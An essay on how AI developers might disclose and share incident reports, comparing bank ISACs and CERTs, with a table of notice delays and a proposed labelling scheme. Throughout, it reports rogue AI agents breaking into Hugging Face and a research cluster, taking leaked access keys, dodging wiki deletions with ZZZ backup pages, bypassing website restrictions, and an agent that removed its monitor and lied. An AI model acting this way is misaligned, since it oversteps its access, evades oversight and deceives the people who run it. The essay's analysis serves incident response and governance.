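A developer can often change a hosted model for everyone at once. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted its own researchers' access to it. A bank can't disable a program that an intruder has used against it, because the intruder still has the program. When a developer can stop the harm at the source, nobody else has to act, and the reason for keeping the flaw secret may no longer apply after a few days.

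But central repair doesn't clean a wiki or replace a stolen password, so victims still need details, as SolarWinds' customers did. It also doesn't reach downloaded models, because a developer can't recall weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after releasing them. An embargo on a jailbreak for such a model has no natural end date, since the old copies will never get the fix. Honest operators can still add filters around the model if someone tells them what to block, but criminals running their own copies won't add them.

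The other difference is that when the incident is the model's own conduct, there may be no outside attacker for a public warning to tip off, which removes the main argument for a vetted circle. In the invented case of 1,000 exposed defenders, publishing was better than telling only the circle whenever publicity didn't raise the risk.

There are two exceptions. Agents that are still running can read the web, and those on DseWiki noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies under names starting with ZZZ. A developer should therefore stop its agents before it publishes. People can also copy what agents did. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer who searched for traces of the agents, found that they had picked up access keys that others had carelessly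 left online. Anyone who publishes the location of such a key before its owner has cancelled it makes it available to criminals.

AI developers also have different interests from banks, because they are the source of these incidents, while banks in a sharing circle are the victims. A bank that stays quiet hurts the other banks, which can retaliate by cutting it off. If OpenAI stays quiet about a chemistry wiki, no other developer loses anything, and several of them have similar cases of their own to explain. The threat of being cut off keeps banks honest with each other, but it doesn't protect a teacher who isn't a member.

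It's harder to say how much this interest in silence has affected what companies do. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that efforts inside OpenAI to widen its investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said claims that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident were false. Willison thought a cover-up would make no sense when the evidence was on public websites. Confusion and caution could explain a delay of several weeks without any plan to hide the case, but the result for the owners of the affected sites was the same either way.

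### Leaks from a circle of six

Sharing reports with only a few companies may not keep the risk of a leak low, because many people at each company may be able to read them. If 50 staff at each of the six firms can open a shared collection, 300 people have access, as many as in the hypothetical circle with a 26% risk of a leak.

The contents are also more dangerous than most of what ISACs handle. An attacker can do little with another attacker's old network address, but even people with no technical skill can often use a jailbreak as it is, and a collection puts many jailbreaks in one place. Members could reduce the danger by doing as CERTs do and reporting each problem to the companies that have to fix it. A jailbreak that works only on Google's model, for example, needs to go only to Google.

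Sharing incident details with competitors carries risks even when the recipients handle them honestly. A competitor that receives a list of another model's weaknesses could use it to win over a hesitant customer. An engineer who leaves for a new employer can return the files but will remember the useful parts. That matters most for capabilities of concern, where the secret may be a training method. These risks are a reason for caution, though there are no public examples of them yet.

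AI developers also face an insider threat from their own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached secrets stored there. Members should keep a shared jailbreak collection on separate systems from models under test, which could otherwise gain access to it.

Leaks to the press have sometimes helped outsiders. The reporting on when OpenAI knew about the wiki relied on people inside or close to the company. In a group of banks that share incident details, a member who talks to the press usually helps the attacker. But when an AI developer withholds news that victims need, a leak may protect the victims, and confidentiality rules for AI companies should leave room for it.

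### Who would be left out

Some of the most widely downloadable models come from developers outside the forum. On 14 October a volunteer post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reported that MiniMax models, GLM models and xAI's Grok 4.5 had tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs. The investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded. None of these models comes from a forum member. Anyone can run a benchmark on a model they have downloaded, so the person who needs a warning may not be the model's maker.

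Giving every foreign laboratory access to a jailbreak collection would be reckless, for the reasons that led Microsoft to limit what some partners receive. But laboratories that are left out entirely may repeat a known fault in testing methods, and the resulting harm could reach people in any country. Microsoft's tiers are a workable compromise. A Chinese laboratory could receive a description of the fault and the safeguard against it, but not the jailbreak or the agents' records.

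Excluding academics and volunteers from an AI incident-sharing group would be a bigger mistake than excluding a small water utility from WaterISAC. The utility would lose protection, but WaterISAC seldom depends on small utilities to discover attacks. In 2026, outsiders discovered many of the AI incidents. The government website report had contributors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and some of the wiki hunters organised themselves on a chat server called Swarmchasers. A group that admitted only developers would have denied these people the data they needed.

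Open participation had a drawback. Axios noted that much of what the volunteers found had not been independently confirmed, and that most of the new sites could not yet be linked to any company. The COVID-19 coalition had the same problem with its volunteers. Vetted analysts would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would need to know there was something to look for.

Small firms that build products on someone else's model fall between these groups. They can't repair the model, but they can withdraw an agent's access to their customers' files. They need to know quickly which tasks are unsafe, but the forum's agreement has no channel for telling them.

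### Pledges without a measure

The public knows how far Automated Indicator Sharing declined because an inspector general tracked it, but nobody counts what AI developers share. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 already had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. The agents began posting on the German wiki that month, and OpenAI did not announce it. Perhaps the wiki case didn't meet the company's definition of critical.

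On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing behaviour that departs from what developers intended. With it, the company released six reports covering the previous six months. That is more than most developers have offered, but readers can't tell how many incidents went unreported. Free Press Journal relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them with no known harm.

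Companies could publish the time between an incident and the first notice to the people it affected. The public record already allows a rough version:

| Incident | First known notice | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic's public report, 9 October | 83 |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI to Services Australia, 10 September | 84 |
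| DseWiki, from 24 May | Independent researchers, 4 September | 103 |
| Canada's national archive, 28 May | Transluce to the Canadian government, 28 September | 123 |

The median time from incident to notice is 84 days. These five cases are not a fair sample, and the count includes time when the developer may not have known. Still, the fastest notice went to the victim that had already found the intruder and disclosed it publicly.

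Governments have so far asked little of AI developers. On 16 October three US agencies, including CISA, published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which agents escape their operators' control, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. A Senate bill would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours, but only those that pose an acute risk to national security, so an incident involving a teacher's wiki would not qualify. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI answered the European Union's questions, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

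### The developers' side

Developers have reasonable grounds for not publishing everything at once, because investigations take time and early statements can be wrong. Anthropic searched 141,000 test transcripts and announced three break-ins in July. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, but it missed a fourth case, from January. It found that case in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The lesson is probably to publish early and correct later. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew whose agents were involved, and no great harm followed.

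OpenAI told ITPro that it was ranking its cases by how badly they affected others, and that nothing it had found matched the Hugging Face case in severity or scale. That ranking is sensible with thousands of records to read. It explains why a wiki full of spam would be reviewed late, but not why OpenAI did not tell the host once it knew.

Victims' privacy is a better argument for withholding details. Anthropic notified the three organisations and left their names out of its public statement, as an ISAC would. A company has a right to be angry if it is named in the news because someone else's model guessed its password. But a developer can give the number of victims, their industries and the dates without naming anyone, as OpenAI did when it reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services.

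Copying is a risk while flaws remain open. OpenAI and Hugging Face seem to have handled this well by repairing or reporting the flaws first. Lawsuits are another worry, since the law firm Steptoe points out that the messages agents leave for one another could become evidence in American courts, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to say as little as possible about them.

Finally, developers say they have no agreed standard to follow. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI wrote it was "past time" to define one and said it was working with dozens of regulators. They are right that there is a gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.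 A standard would help companies decide which of thousands of minor cases to publish, but they don't need one to email a website's owner.

### One incident report under four labels

The Traffic Light Protocol would let a developer publish most details of an incident while holding back the dangerous ones. A developer might divide a report on a case like the German wiki or Hugging Face as follows.

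| Label | What it would cover | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Working credentials, unrepaired flaws, the names of people in the records | The owner of the account or the maker of the flawed software |
| AMBER | Jailbreak texts, full records of the agents' actions, faults in the test environment | Staff at other developers and testing companies who have to make repairs |
| GREEN | Names, phrases and network addresses that identify agents still at large | Website hosts, university security teams, national CERTs |
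| CLEAR | Dates, the model involved, the number and kind of victims, what site owners should check | Anyone |

An AMBER report would reach fewer people than a developer might expect. A small firm that rents a model to answer its customers' emails probably doesn't count as a client under FIRST's definition, so the developer would have to write a GREEN or CLEAR version for that firm.

The labels should also be relaxed quickly. Once OpenAI had stopped the agents, publishing the names and phrases they had used could no longer tip them off, and it would have let every site owner search for those traces. The traces became public only when the wiki researchers released their own data. A stolen access key can move from RED to the public report as soon as its owner has cancelled it. Jailbreaks for downloadable models should stay restricted longest, because the old copies remain vulnerable.
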